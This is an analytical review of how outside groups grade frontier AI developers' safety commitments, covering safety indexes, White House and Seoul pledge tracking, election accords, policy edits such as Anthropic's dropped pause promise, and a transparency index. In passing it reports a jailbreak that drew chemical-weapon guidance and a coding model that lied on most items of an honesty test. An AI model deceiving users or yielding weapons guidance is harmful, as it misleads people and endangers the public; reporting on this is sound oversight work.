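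Anthropic's overall score barely changed, but it improved in four domains and got worse in two. Its Risk Assessment grade fell from B to C+, and OpenAI's fell by the same amount. The lower grades don't necessarily mean that either company became less careful. The latest survey asked for more detail on developers' financial and other ties to outside testers, which may have led to stricter grading, and reviewers complained that almost no company pays for truly independent review. Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-, although one reviewer thought the company's retreat from a promise to pause development had damaged frameworks across the industry.

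Meta's rise is the clearest case of a real change, at least in what the company publishes. It had released a new framework and a long safety report on its model Muse Spark, with tests covering biology, cyberattacks and loss of control. Its grades improved in four domains but fell from D+ to D- in Current Harms, perhaps partly because the institute had added indicators on major incidents and military use. The evidence on incidents included a jury's finding that Meta had endangered children, with penalties of $375 million. The institute also had no results for Muse Spark on any of its four sets of benchmarks.

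xAI's decline is harder to explain. Its safety framework dates from August 2025, so the panel had the same text in both editions, yet the grade fell from D+ to D. That can't be due to a change in the document. The panel may have judged it against competitors' newer frameworks, even though the institute tells reviewers to apply absolute standards. xAI also lost ground on governance and information sharing, and this time it did not answer the survey.

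DeepSeek fell furthest. The institute found no published tests for dangerous capabilities in DeepSeek's V4 model, which is a good reason for the F in Risk Assessment. The company's governance grade fell from D to F, although the sheet lists no incident, dispute or leak in that area. Some reviewers thought there was little to evaluate, while others gave developers in this position some credit for having no reported retaliation.

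Rankings make some of these changes look larger. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that Meta had climbed from sixth to fourth and xAI had dropped from fourth to seventh. But only 0.07 points separated fourth place from sixth in Winter 2025, so Meta's gain of 0.22 points is a better measure of its progress than its rise of two places.

Current Harms grades did not all move in the same direction after the two new indicators were added. OpenAI rose from C- to C even though the sheet now described several lawsuits over deaths linked to ChatGPT. Anthropic, Z.ai and Alibaba also rose, and DeepSeek fell. The models and their benchmark results changed at the same time, so it is impossible to know what the grades would have been under the old indicators.

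### How far the evidence supports the grades

The institute has to trust what companies report. Google's whistleblowing policy, for example, scores 5.6, almost the same as Anthropic's, though the policy isn't public and the score depends heavily on Google's survey answers. The institute leaves out how well companies protect their model weights because companies disclose so little about it.

Some of the evidence also seems to be misplaced. The sheet on Current Harms lists survey answers about emergency drills and round-the-clock staffing under Alibaba Cloud, but Alibaba did not answer the survey. The answers may belong to Z.ai, whose incident response arrangements the reviewers praised. It is unclear whether the panel noticed.

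Benchmarks are a limited substitute for evidence of harm. Alibaba has the highest average score on HELM Safety, which tests how models handle topics such as violence, fraud and discrimination. It scored 0.98 out of 1, ahead of OpenAI (0.97) and Anthropic (0.96). One reviewer said that passing such tests shows little more than basic functionality. The institute suggests treating benchmark scores as a minimum, because they don't capture harms such as psychosis linked to chatbots or people's growing dependence on chatbots.

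Some of the benchmark figures are also easy to misread. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro has a score of 0.00 on a test of social bias, but its HELM Safety average of 0.87 is correct only if that test is left out. The zero is probably a technical failure, but the sheet doesn't explain it. The sheet also describes one figure as the rate at which models refuse dangerous virology questions, then averages it as if lower were better. The figure is presumably the share of questions that the models answered, so Mistral's 100%, which looks like a perfect record, would mean that its model refused none of them.

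The new indicator on incidents brings the domain closer to measuring real harm, but many of its entries are allegations in lawsuits that the companies dispute. A developer with more users will also tend to have more incidents, and the sheet does not adjust for this. The entries for DeepSeek and Mistral include cyberattacks against the companies themselves.

Reviewers could choose their own weights, which led to some uneven results. The Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers explicitly weighed military use only for Anthropic, criticising a reported link between its model and a deadly strike on an Iranian school. Anthropic has neither confirmed nor denied involvement. But OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and Mistral also work with armed forces, and Anthropic had refused a Pentagon contract that lacked limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. The criticism may be justified, but the panel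 should have weighed military use for the other companies too.

The Safety Frameworks grades are also uneven. The scale gives an F to a developer with no credible framework, but Z.ai and Alibaba, which have published none, each got a D-, partly because reviewers credited them for having safety teams. DeepSeek signed the same general Chinese commitments as those two and got an F. xAI, which has a framework, finished only one step above Z.ai and Alibaba.

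Fixed weights would not necessarily be better, since a formula may not reflect that one serious failure matters more than several minor achievements. The larger problem is that the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell a C that every reviewer gave from an average of As and Fs. Confidentiality probably helps reviewers be frank about companies that their colleagues or students may work for. The institute could still publish the highest and lowest grades in each domain without naming the reviewers.

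## Scoring developers against their 2023 White House commitments

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments made to the Biden administration. They used the companies' own promises as the standard, whereas the AI Safety Index leaves its reviewers to decide what good practice looks like. OpenAI came first with 83%, Apple came last with 13%, and the average was about 52%.

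Seven companies signed the commitments in July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, NVIDIA, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed that September, and Apple in July 2024. Several of these companies don't build frontier models, which later complicated the scoring. The three-page document they signed sets no penalties and assigns no one to check compliance.

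### From a promise to yes-or-no questions

The researchers split the eight commitments into 30 indicators, using the commitments' own wording. A company gets 1 point for an indicator if its public documents show that it did what the indicator describes, and 0 if they don't. Its overall score is its share of the 30 points.

| Commitment | Indicators | A notable result |
|---|---|---|
| Test models by attacking them | 3 | Only Anthropic and OpenAI covered every risk listed |
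| Share information about risks | 4 | Only Anthropic and OpenAI shared non-public information with the government |
| Protect model weights | 3 | Lowest average, 17% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 2 | Average of 34%, with eight companies on 0% |
| Mark AI-generated audio and images | 4 | Highest average, 92% |
| Report publicly on models | 7 | All 16 companies reported capabilities |
| Research risks to society | 4 | Only Google and Inflection showed that they empower their trust and safety teams |
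| Help with society's greatest challenges | 3 | No company did enough to help citizens understand AI |

In the seventh commitment, on risks to society, companies "commit generally" to several broad aims, such as advancing privacy. Wang and colleagues turned it into four questions:

| Indicator | What earns the point | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empower trust and safety teams | Documents name such a team and show that it has resources or authority | 0 (a safety committee, but no mention of a trust and safety team) | 0 (a general aim to speed up safety work) |
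| Advance AI safety research | Research or research tools for safeguards and safety tests | 1 (its Preparedness Framework) | 1 (research on supervising and interpreting models) |
| Advance privacy | Steps to reduce privacy risks in models' outputs or stored user data | 1 (limits on personal information in training and outputs) | 0 (no evidence found) |
| Protect children | Work against child sexual abuse material | 1 (partnerships with two child-protection groups) | 1 (reports such material to a national centre) |

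OpenAI gets three of the four points and Anthropic gets two. Scoring these four indicators is far easier than judging whether a company is "advancing privacy" in general, but none of them covers research on harmful bias and discrimination, which the commitment's title mentions. Adobe got no credit for its fairness research because the scorers didn't count it as safety research. OpenAI got its research point for a policy document, although it had published safety research.

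The scorers also gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships, despite using end-to-end encryption that prevents it from detecting child exploitation on its platforms. Wang and colleagues question whether such vague promises mean much.

Because every indicator counts equally, public reporting makes up 23% of the total, while rewards for reporting flaws make up only 7%. A developer scores as much for describing what its model can do, which also helps to market it, as for having a programme to stop employees from stealing the model.

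### How the scorers reached their answers

The researchers used only information that companies had deliberately published by 31 December 2024, such as model cards, policies, research papers and blog posts. They excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. They supplemented their own search by asking an AI search tool what each company had done on each indicator, then checked the documents it found.

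Two of the four researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator, giving a source and a quotation for each. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the other 117 by discussion. Wang and colleagues call this substantial agreement, but much of it could be due to chance. Companies earned about half of all the points, so two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about half the time. On a scale where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, the scorers reached roughly (0.756 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5), or 0.51.

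The scorers initially disagreed on about seven indicators per company, and the researchers attribute much of this disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments. Because OpenAI and Anthropic are only one point apart, this level of disagreement makes the order of the leading companies uncertain. Readers can check the published reason for every score.

### Early signers did better

| Score | Companies |
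|---|---|
| 83% | OpenAI |
| 80% | Anthropic |
| 77% | Google |
| 73% | Microsoft |
| 67% | Amazon, Meta |
| 53% | IBM |
| 50% | NVIDIA, Salesforce |
| 43% | Cohere |
| 37% | Adobe, Inflection, Palantir, Scale AI, Stability AI |
| 13% | Apple |

The July 2023 signers averaged 69%, and the September 2023 signers averaged 45%. Both groups had at least 15 months between signing and the evidence cut-off, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments suited the July signers' businesses better. Apple had only five months, so its low score is harder to interpret.

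Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, averaged 74%, against 41% for the other companies. This comparison is almost the same as the one by signing date, because the Forum's six members all signed in July 2023. The only other July 2023 signer, Inflection, scored 37%. The data can't show whether signing early, joining the Forum or being a leading developer made the difference.

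The paper's two versions give averages between 52% and 54%. Much of the discrepancy comes from Palantir's score for protecting model weights. The scoring tables give it all three points because it doesn't build frontier models, but the text lists it among the 11 companies that scored 0%. The reported average of 17% for this commitment leaves out those points, counting 8 of a possible 48 across the 16 companies. Including them raises the average to 23%.

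Similar default points explain much of the 92% average for marking AI-generated content. Half the companies, including Anthropic, made no audio or image models, so they automatically got four points, worth 13 percentage points of their overall score. Anthropic earned 20 points, or 77%, on the 26 indicators that applied to it.

### When silence counts as failure

A score of 0 means that the researchers didn't find enough public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything about their conduct, so a company could have fulfilled the other seven privately and still scored very badly on them.

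Wang and colleagues acknowledge this but give several reasons for scoring companies on disclosure. The commitments were public and high-profile, and the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. Relying on companies' own publications also treats them equally, because each controls what it discloses. Each of the three points on model weights went to at least one company, which the researchers take as a sign that others could disclose more without weakening their security.

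These are good reasons to want more disclosure, but silence is still weak evidence of a broken promise. Suppose half of all companies have a programme to detect insider threats, and one in five of those describes it publicly. Out of 100 companies, 10 would get the point, and 40 of the 90 that scored zero would still have a programme. A zero would therefore lower the chance that a company has a programme only from 50% to 44%.

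These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's zero for insider threats is a real example of the problem. The source listed beside that score is an article headlined "OpenAI is Hiring Someone to Investigate its Own Employees". One vacancy isn't a programme, and the scoring rules excluded journalism, but the article is a reason to doubt that OpenAI was doing nothing. Google got only one of the three points on model weights, fewer than OpenAI or Anthropic, although Stein-Perlman had conceded that Google probably had better security than either. Meta got none, but it had openly released the weights of its Llama models, and the commitment covers only proprietary and unreleased weights.

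A company's silence is much stronger evidence of inaction on other commitments. A company that publishes no safety evaluations has failed to report them, and one that offers rewards for finding flaws has every reason to advertise them, since researchers won't respond to an offer they haven't heard of. The 34% average for offering these rewards is therefore a better measure of what companies do than the 17% average for securing model weights.

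For model weights, it would be clearer to say that, excluding Palantir, public evidence supported 8 of the 45 applicable points and the other 37 were unproven. This would still put pressure on companies to explain themselves, without implying that 11 of them leave their models unguarded.

Relying on public documents can also produce scores that are too high. The researchers credited members of the Frontier Model Forum with sharing information about risks largely because they belonged to it. But the Forum announced a formal agreement to share such information only in March 2025, after the evidence cut-off (*FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*). Members may have shared information informally before then, but membership alone didn't prove it. The two affected indicators account for at most 7 of the roughly 33 percentage points by which members outscored other companies.

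Some zeros may be mistakes. The scorers found "no relevant evidence" that Amazon used outsiders to attack its models, yet they wrote in explaining another Amazon score that the company reported both internal and external red-teaming.

### Sending a report to see who answers

In February 2024 a researcher working in a personal capacity looked for ways to report flaws to the companies that had made commitments to the American and British governments, then submitted test reports to see whether the channels worked. The test covered ordinary security holes as well as flaws in how a model behaves, such as jailbreaks, which get round its safeguards.

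Google and NVIDIA scored 20 out of 20. Microsoft and Google DeepMind, which was scored separately from Google, each got 18. Anthropic got 13, OpenAI 12, Amazon 6 and Stability AI 1. A company that only listed an email address and answered queries would have scored 17, enough for the top five. The researcher found an email address for every press office within minutes, so the companies knew how to make themselves easy to contact.

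A test like this can detect a form that doesn't work, an inbox nobody reads or a channel that outsiders can't find. Wang and colleagues gave both Anthropic and OpenAI full marks for rewarding outside reports, although neither did especially well in the live test. These results are compatible because the White House promise was about rewards, while the British one was about clear and effective ways to make a report. A company can pay a small group of invited testers and still be hard for anyone else to reach, or answer every email without paying anyone. Anthropic also expanded its rewards programme later in 2024.

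A programme's rules can also be hard to interpret. Wang and colleagues credited OpenAI with including problems with its models in its rewards programme. In Transformer's July 2024 news article *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, Stein-Perlman said that the programme excluded such problems. He also thought that programmes with large exclusions arguably complied, because the promise was so vague. Submitting a report about a jailbreak would show whether the company accepts one, but it wouldn't settle what the promise required.

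More recent evidence suggests that reporting is still difficult. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, found that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with a specific route for reporting jailbreaks. For the most dangerous topics, such as biological weapons, researchers had to be accepted into a programme and sign a confidentiality agreement. xAI, which never signed the White House commitments, tells people to email reports about its models to a safety address. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed a report of a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

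Someone reading xAI's policy could reasonably have given the company credit for the address. One unanswered email doesn't show how xAI handles every report, and even a prompt reply doesn't prove that a company fixes the flaw. Live tests also work only for services open to outsiders. Nobody can check the security of model weights by email, and trying to steal them would be illegal.

### Asking companies what they did

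The Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) assesses a different set of promises. In February 2024, 27 technology companies signed an accord to limit deceptive AI content in elections. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, asked all 27 that December what they had done, and 12 replied. It combined these replies with the companies' answers to a US senator and their updates on the accord's website.

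The Brennan Center used each company's account to rate the accord's eight commitments as met, partly met, or not met. A commitment also got the lowest rating if the company gave no information about it. A separate "not applicable" rating meant that the chip designer Arm neither gained nor lost from rules on election content. This is better than the automatic points Palantir received.

The Brennan Center still treated silence as failure, but it showed how often it had done so. In its appendix on the method, *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), 65.5% of the "not met" ratings were for companies that had filed no report. The rest were for commitments that companies had skipped in their reports. Silence is more revealing here than in the White House study because the companies had ignored a direct question, and the accord included a promise to be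 transparent with the public.

Asking a company directly can settle questions that its public documents leave open. When Transformer asked Meta whether it tested its models for the ability to copy themselves, which the White House commitments mention, a spokesperson said it didn't do so specifically. Meta did test for autonomous hacking skills, which it considered a possible precursor. A search of public documents could have shown only that Meta hadn't mentioned tests for self-copying. Companies can also explain why they think a commitment doesn't apply to them, or describe work they have never published.

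But the Brennan Center accepted all these answers as truthful, so a company could improve its rating by replying carefully, without changing its conduct. Google received "partly met" on educating the public for a general statement that it supported media literacy, and "met" for a more detailed answer to the senator, which mentioned €25 million in funding. Companies also tend to interpret their promises generously. Meta has said it fulfilled the White House commitment on sharing information by publishing material about its models, but Wang and colleagues required more than public disclosure.

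Asking companies about security doesn't reveal much either if they answer in general terms. The Brennan Center's letters to Amazon and Google also asked about the White House commitments. Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon, called security a priority and described how the company encrypts customers' data. Google wrote that it trained and stored its models within its own infrastructure, under its security framework. Neither reply explained which employees could access the model weights or how the company watched for insider threats. An auditor with access to a company's systems could check both, and the Brennan Center recommends that signatories of future accords pay into a common fund for independent audits.

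## Tracking the Seoul commitments and later changes in policy

The White House and election studies each assessed companies' promises once. The Midas Project, a watchdog nonprofit founded in early 2024, has tried to follow them over time. It graded the sixteen original Seoul signatories at their February 2025 deadline, and it now monitors how developers edit and apply their safety policies. Edits matter because a developer can remove a promise it would have broken and still comply fully with its current policy.

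### Grades at the deadline

The Seoul Tracker went online on 10 February 2025, the day the frameworks were due. It divides the Seoul commitments into five components and gives each signatory a letter grade. Nine days later, The Midas Project (2025) announced that ten of the sixteen companies had fallen short on at least one component. Six got an F, and Anthropic's B- was the highest grade.

METR also lists six of the original sixteen as having no framework for severe risks. If these are the companies that got an F, the other four that fell short, which would include Meta and xAI, had published incomplete frameworks. *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article by Gallagher in The Midas Project's newsletter, reports that xAI's first version was a draft made up largely of placeholders and that a fuller one came six months late. A count of published frameworks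 would not show this.

The Midas Project found risk thresholds vague at every company, though it gave OpenAI, Google and Anthropic credit for covering biological weapons, cyberattacks and deceptive models. Some promises came with large exceptions. Meta promised to prevent theft of a dangerous model only as far as was "technically feasible and commercially practicable", and Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. A grader has to decide whether a promise with such a condition fulfils the Seoul commitment.

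The tracker's author wrote, "Don't take the grades too seriously", and described them as "one opinionated take" on the commitments as written and, where there was evidence, as implemented. The finding that a company published nothing is therefore much more reliable than the difference between two middling grades.

The grades also went out of date quickly. Anthropic got its B- when version 2.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy was in force, and it had revised the policy seven times by July 2026.

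### From one version to the next

Tracking edits involves saving each version of a policy, comparing it with the next, classifying each change, and publishing the result. Saving and comparing are mostly mechanical. METR's list of frameworks helps with both because it gives the dates when each developer first published and last updated its policy, though it does not include an assessment of the changes. Anthropic also publishes marked-up comparisons for most of its recent revisions.

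Classifying an edit is much harder, as changes to Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons show. In version 3.0, from February 2026, a model reached the threshold if it could significantly help, for example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing to make a weapon far more damaging than COVID-19. In version 3.4, released in July, the model must be able to replace one of the world-leading specialists that a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit, but the weapon only has to be comparable to COVID-19. The newer threshold requires more help from the model but less harm from the weapon, and it defines both more precisely. Anyone labeling this edit "stronger" or "weaker" for a tracker would have to guess which change matters most.

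A clarification can also change what a developer seems to have promised. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy had a threshold for AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". In April Anthropic explained that this meant doubling the pace of progress in AI capabilities, not doubling researchers' productivity. A model would probably double productivity first, since that wouldn't necessarily double progress. Anthropic says the edit didn't significantly change the policy's substance, but anyone who had thought the threshold referred to productivity would now find it looser.

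### Departures from an unchanged policy

The Midas Project publishes its findings on a dashboard called Watchtower, which covers apparent violations as well as edits. Gallagher sorts recent cases into evading the rules, ignoring them and changing them.

One case of evasion concerns OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026. It was the first model OpenAI classified as having High capability in cybersecurity, and Gallagher argues that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that can also work autonomously for long periods. It acknowledged that it had no robust way to test for that ability. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, found the wording clear, but nobody had the authority to settle the question before the release.

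The other concerns an update to Gemini 3's Deep Think mode that Google released the same month. It scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson first told The Midas Project that the existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then added that Google had carried out further ones. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and The Midas Project suspected from the timing that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. Either way, the jump in the score was a good reason to publish new evaluations.

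The case against xAI is easier to judge. In August 2025, xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, an honesty test. One week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. xAI argued that the threshold didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher thinks the risk of losing control may be greater when a model acts as an agent, as coding models often do.

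Outsiders could identify xAI's violation because the company had set a numerical threshold. A developer that had promised only to release "sufficiently honest" models could have released the same model without obviously breaking its commitment. A list of violations can therefore make developers with more specific commitments look worse.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The most widely discussed edit came on 24 February 2026, when Anthropic replaced version 2.2 of its policy with version 3.0. The table compares the old wording with the new wording in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026).

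| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "we will restrict model deployment and further scaling" | "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| What it refers to | What Anthropic does if it can't show that it has the required safeguards | Anthropic's recommendations for keeping risk low across the industry |
| When Anthropic promises to hold back | When a model needs stronger safeguards than Anthropic can provide | When it has a clear lead, or when all its close competitors have strong safeguards |

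The old promise had exceptions. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same level of assurance, and the company could have grounds to lower its safeguards if a competitor was less careful. But by default the company would hold back, whatever other developers did.

Under version 3.0, Anthropic still promises to delay development and deployment in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can show that catastrophic risk is contained. "Highly capable" roughly means able to automate or dramatically speed up the work of large research teams, so a model that was dangerous only because it could help make biological weapons wouldn't trigger either promise.

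The two promises also don't apply if Anthropic has one close competitor with weak safeguards. This situation seems likely, and Anthropic gives it as its reason for the change. The company acknowledges that it "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation in a statement to Business Insider, quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

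Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a more revealing reason. He told Gallagher that the policy had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting that they had them could force a very costly slowdown. He didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. But two weeks before version 3.0, Anthropic had written that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out confidently that its models had crossed the old policy's threshold for automating AI research.

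These reasons are plausible, and a promise is flawed if it encourages a company to underestimate its own models. But the competitive pressure was foreseeable. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that developers would easily discard such policies "once they become inconvenient". The timing gives outsiders reason to doubt that another voluntary promise would last once it became hard to keep.

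Anthropic also added new duties. It now publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, and outside reviewers assess some of these reports. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which it calls "not hard commitments", but it promises to grade its progress openly. By April it had reported achieving two of the goals. In version 3.1 it added that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. Any company is free to do that, and saying so is much weaker than promising to pause.

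### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Karnofsky defended the change in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy, and that Anthropic had warned it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. He accepted that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", and that this was Anthropic's fault.

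A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* replied that Anthropic employees had described the policy in those terms more than a dozen times and had said people should hold the company to it. A tracker that compares documents can't record promises made in conversation, even though people may have relied on them more than on the written policy.

Outside groups recorded Anthropic's change to its Responsible Scaling Policy in different ways. METR added the new version to its list. GovAI's researchers called it the policy's most significant update yet. Stelling and colleagues noted that Anthropic had removed its "unilateral pause commitments" but did not rescore the policy. Gallagher classed the change as changing the rules and considered it the most important of her cases, because current laws can't prevent it. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders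 who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

The Future of Life Institute told Anthropic to reverse its "walk-back" on pausing, although its panel had raised the company's grade for safety frameworks. The two judgments are compatible because the grade covers the whole framework, including the new reports and outside reviews. A compliance check would also have found no violation in the edit itself, since Anthropic followed its own procedure for changing the policy. Neither a compliance record nor an overall grade shows whether Anthropic still promises to pause, so readers have to check the policy's wording.

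### Edits that lowered SaferAI's scores

Stelling and colleagues also list the edits behind some of the lower scores they gave xAI and Google DeepMind. xAI made its changes between February and August 2025, and Google DeepMind between versions 2.0 and 3.0. These are some of them:

| Developer | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | Outside teams would test its safeguards | It "may" give vetted outside teams unredacted versions of its publications |
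| xAI | It would notify law enforcement immediately | It "may notify" law enforcement |
| Google DeepMind | A threshold for speeding up AI research, for example to twice the 2020–2024 rate | Speeding it up compared with "historical rates" |
| Google DeepMind | It "will" update its safety cases, the arguments that a model is safe enough | It "may" do so if monitoring after release makes this necessary |
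| Google DeepMind | Three named councils oversee decisions | An "appropriate governance function" does |

Each change lowered the developer's score on at least one criterion. For example, Google DeepMind scored lower on having a body that advises and challenges its managers because it no longer named the councils.

Google DeepMind also changed its policy so that it can justify releasing a model by how little risk the model adds compared with competitors' models. Stelling and colleagues found no such provision in version 2.0. But in February 2025 the policy already included a caveat about other developers adopting similar protocols, so the later edit turned a general warning into a justification that managers can use in a particular decision.

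This evidence suggests that xAI and Google DeepMind weakened some commitments, but not that either framework got worse overall. xAI's August document was more complete than its February draft, and SaferAI's score for how xAI identifies risks rose sharply over roughly the same period. Google DeepMind's updates added coverage of manipulation, misalignment and the internal use of models. A revision can weaken some commitments while improving the framework in other ways, and an overall score will not show this.

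### Four developers and their pledges to pause

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all "weakened or voided" pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached danger thresholds. It added that some now made pausing conditional on what competitors did. Reviewers called this a "moving goalpost".

The institute's recommendations suggest that it considers some of the four cases more serious than others. It asks Anthropic and Google DeepMind to restore their pause commitments, but its main recommendations for OpenAI and Meta concern other problems, such as the power of OpenAI's leaders to override their safety advisers. Anthropic's change is also much better documented than the others.

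Some of these companies have meanwhile become more willing to talk about a pause. The institute notes that Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed having the option to slow or stop frontier development, and that Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. These statements apply only if well-resourced developers stop at the same time in several countries, including the United States and China, under terms that others can verify. The companies haven't defined what would start or end such a pause, or who would decide.

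Anthropic made the same competitive argument in February, and a pause by one company may well achieve little. But the argument also means that each developer's restraint now depends on an agreement that doesn't exist.

Mistral hasn't published the framework it promised in Seoul, so it has never made a detailed pledge that it could later weaken. It told Axios that the index penalises open models, whose users can build in the safety controls they need. That is an argument for judging Mistral by different criteria, but it doesn't explain why the framework is missing.

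### Why a list of changes isn't enough

Google DeepMind may have replaced its three named councils because it had merged them into a stronger one, or because it wanted to reorganise without republishing its framework. It may also have removed a check on its managers. All three would produce the same edit. Stelling and colleagues note more generally that a developer may strengthen its internal process while simplifying its public document, or may have learned that the original promise was badly designed. Without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't tell these cases from a retreat.

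In October 2024, Anthropic extended the time between its full rounds of testing from three months to six and disclosed that its latest round had been three days late. It explained that the short interval had led staff to test often at the expense of testing well, and it admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Without this explanation, the company would appear to be loosening a rule it had just broken. The explanation doesn't prove the longer interval was justified, but it lets outsiders check whether the later tests were more thorough.

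The developer writes its own log, however, and may play down its changes. Anthropic described version 2.2 as a "minor revision", although the security standard no longer covered theft by employees with access to the systems that process model weights. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model, and that dangerous users were more likely to get round its safeguards than to obtain stolen weights. These may be good reasons, but an outsider might not call the change minor.

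The log is also least detailed for the largest change, version 3.0. Anthropic's version history has no marked-up comparison for that version, and the entry in the policy itself is two sentences with a link to a separate explanation. Anthropic explained its reasoning at length elsewhere, but readers who wanted to know exactly which promises it had removed had to compare the two texts themselves or rely on someone who had.

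### Tracking the new legal duties

California's SB 53 could make policy changes easier to track, since it now requires developers to publicly justify material changes to their frameworks. But Anthropic complies with the law through a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and lacking binding safeguards. If the requirement covers only the compliance framework, Anthropic could rewrite its voluntary policy without publicly justifying the changes. A tracker would therefore need to follow both documents.

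The EU's Code of Practice is harder for outsiders to monitor because developers send their frameworks to the AI Office, not to the public. A forum post, *I'm looking for websites tracking the safety of the various frontier labs*, mentions a grant application for sites that would track compliance with the Code, how close models are to danger thresholds, and how well developers test their models. No tracker dedicated to the Code or to SB 53 appears to have launched in 2026. The Midas Project tracks some of the same things, but it can compare only what developers publish.

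## Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index

Most raters can score only what developers disclose, so a developer can score low because its practice is poor or because it disclosed little. Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models runs an index that scores disclosure itself. The index covers developers of foundation models, large models that people can adapt to many purposes, so it includes some companies that aren't frontier developers, such as Writer and Midjourney.

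The team built the index because it thought companies were becoming more secretive. In Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), Rishi Bommasani, who helped lead the index, cited the example of OpenAI, whose technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, training data and training hardware.

### How a company gets its score

Each edition has 100 indicators in three groups. Upstream indicators cover the data, labour and computing power that go into a model. Model indicators cover its capabilities, risks and safeguards, and downstream indicators cover its use and effects. A company gets 1 or 0 on each indicator, and the total is its score out of 100. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues chose this scale in *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) because a single pass mark leaves less to judgment, though they accepted that it loses some detail.

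The team looks for companies with prominent models and tries to include different countries, business types and kinds of model. It scores each company on one flagship model. Since 2024, companies that submit reports have chosen that model themselves. Two researchers independently score every indicator and settle their differences by discussion. In 2023 they initially agreed on 85.2% of scores. Adjusted for chance, their agreement was 0.67 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, compared with roughly 0.51 for the White House study.

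Each company then sees its scores and the reasons for them. In 2023, companies had two weeks to object and could cite only information already public. Eight of the ten objected, contesting about nine scores each and gaining an average of 1.25 points. Since 2024, companies have also been able to earn points by disclosing new information.

### What earns a point on risk

One indicator in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is whether the company tested the model's risks before release and published the results at release. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI earned the point.

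IBM's report to the team listed scores from a test called ATTAQ, including 0.87 for deception, 0.86 for violence and 0.81 for leaking personal information. Higher scores are better. The results were for Granite 3.0, although IBM's flagship model in this edition was Granite 3.3. IBM earned the point for publishing the figures, whatever their values. Only IBM met a separate indicator that requires the code and prompts outsiders would need to repeat the tests.

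Companies earn a point on another indicator for stating risk thresholds, such as a level of risk that would stop a release or trigger extra checks. Seven of the 13 companies earned it, including IBM, which METR doesn't count as having published a framework for severe risks. Wan and colleagues accept a threshold for any risk the company considers unacceptable, so the indicator is a much weaker test than SaferAI's criteria for thresholds.

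### Three editions

| Edition | Companies | Average | Highest | Lowest | Who gathered the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Meta, 54 | Amazon, 12 | The team |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | BigCode, Hugging Face and ServiceNow (scored together), 85 | Adept, 33 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 41 | IBM, 95 | xAI and Midjourney, 14 | Seven companies, and the team for the other six |

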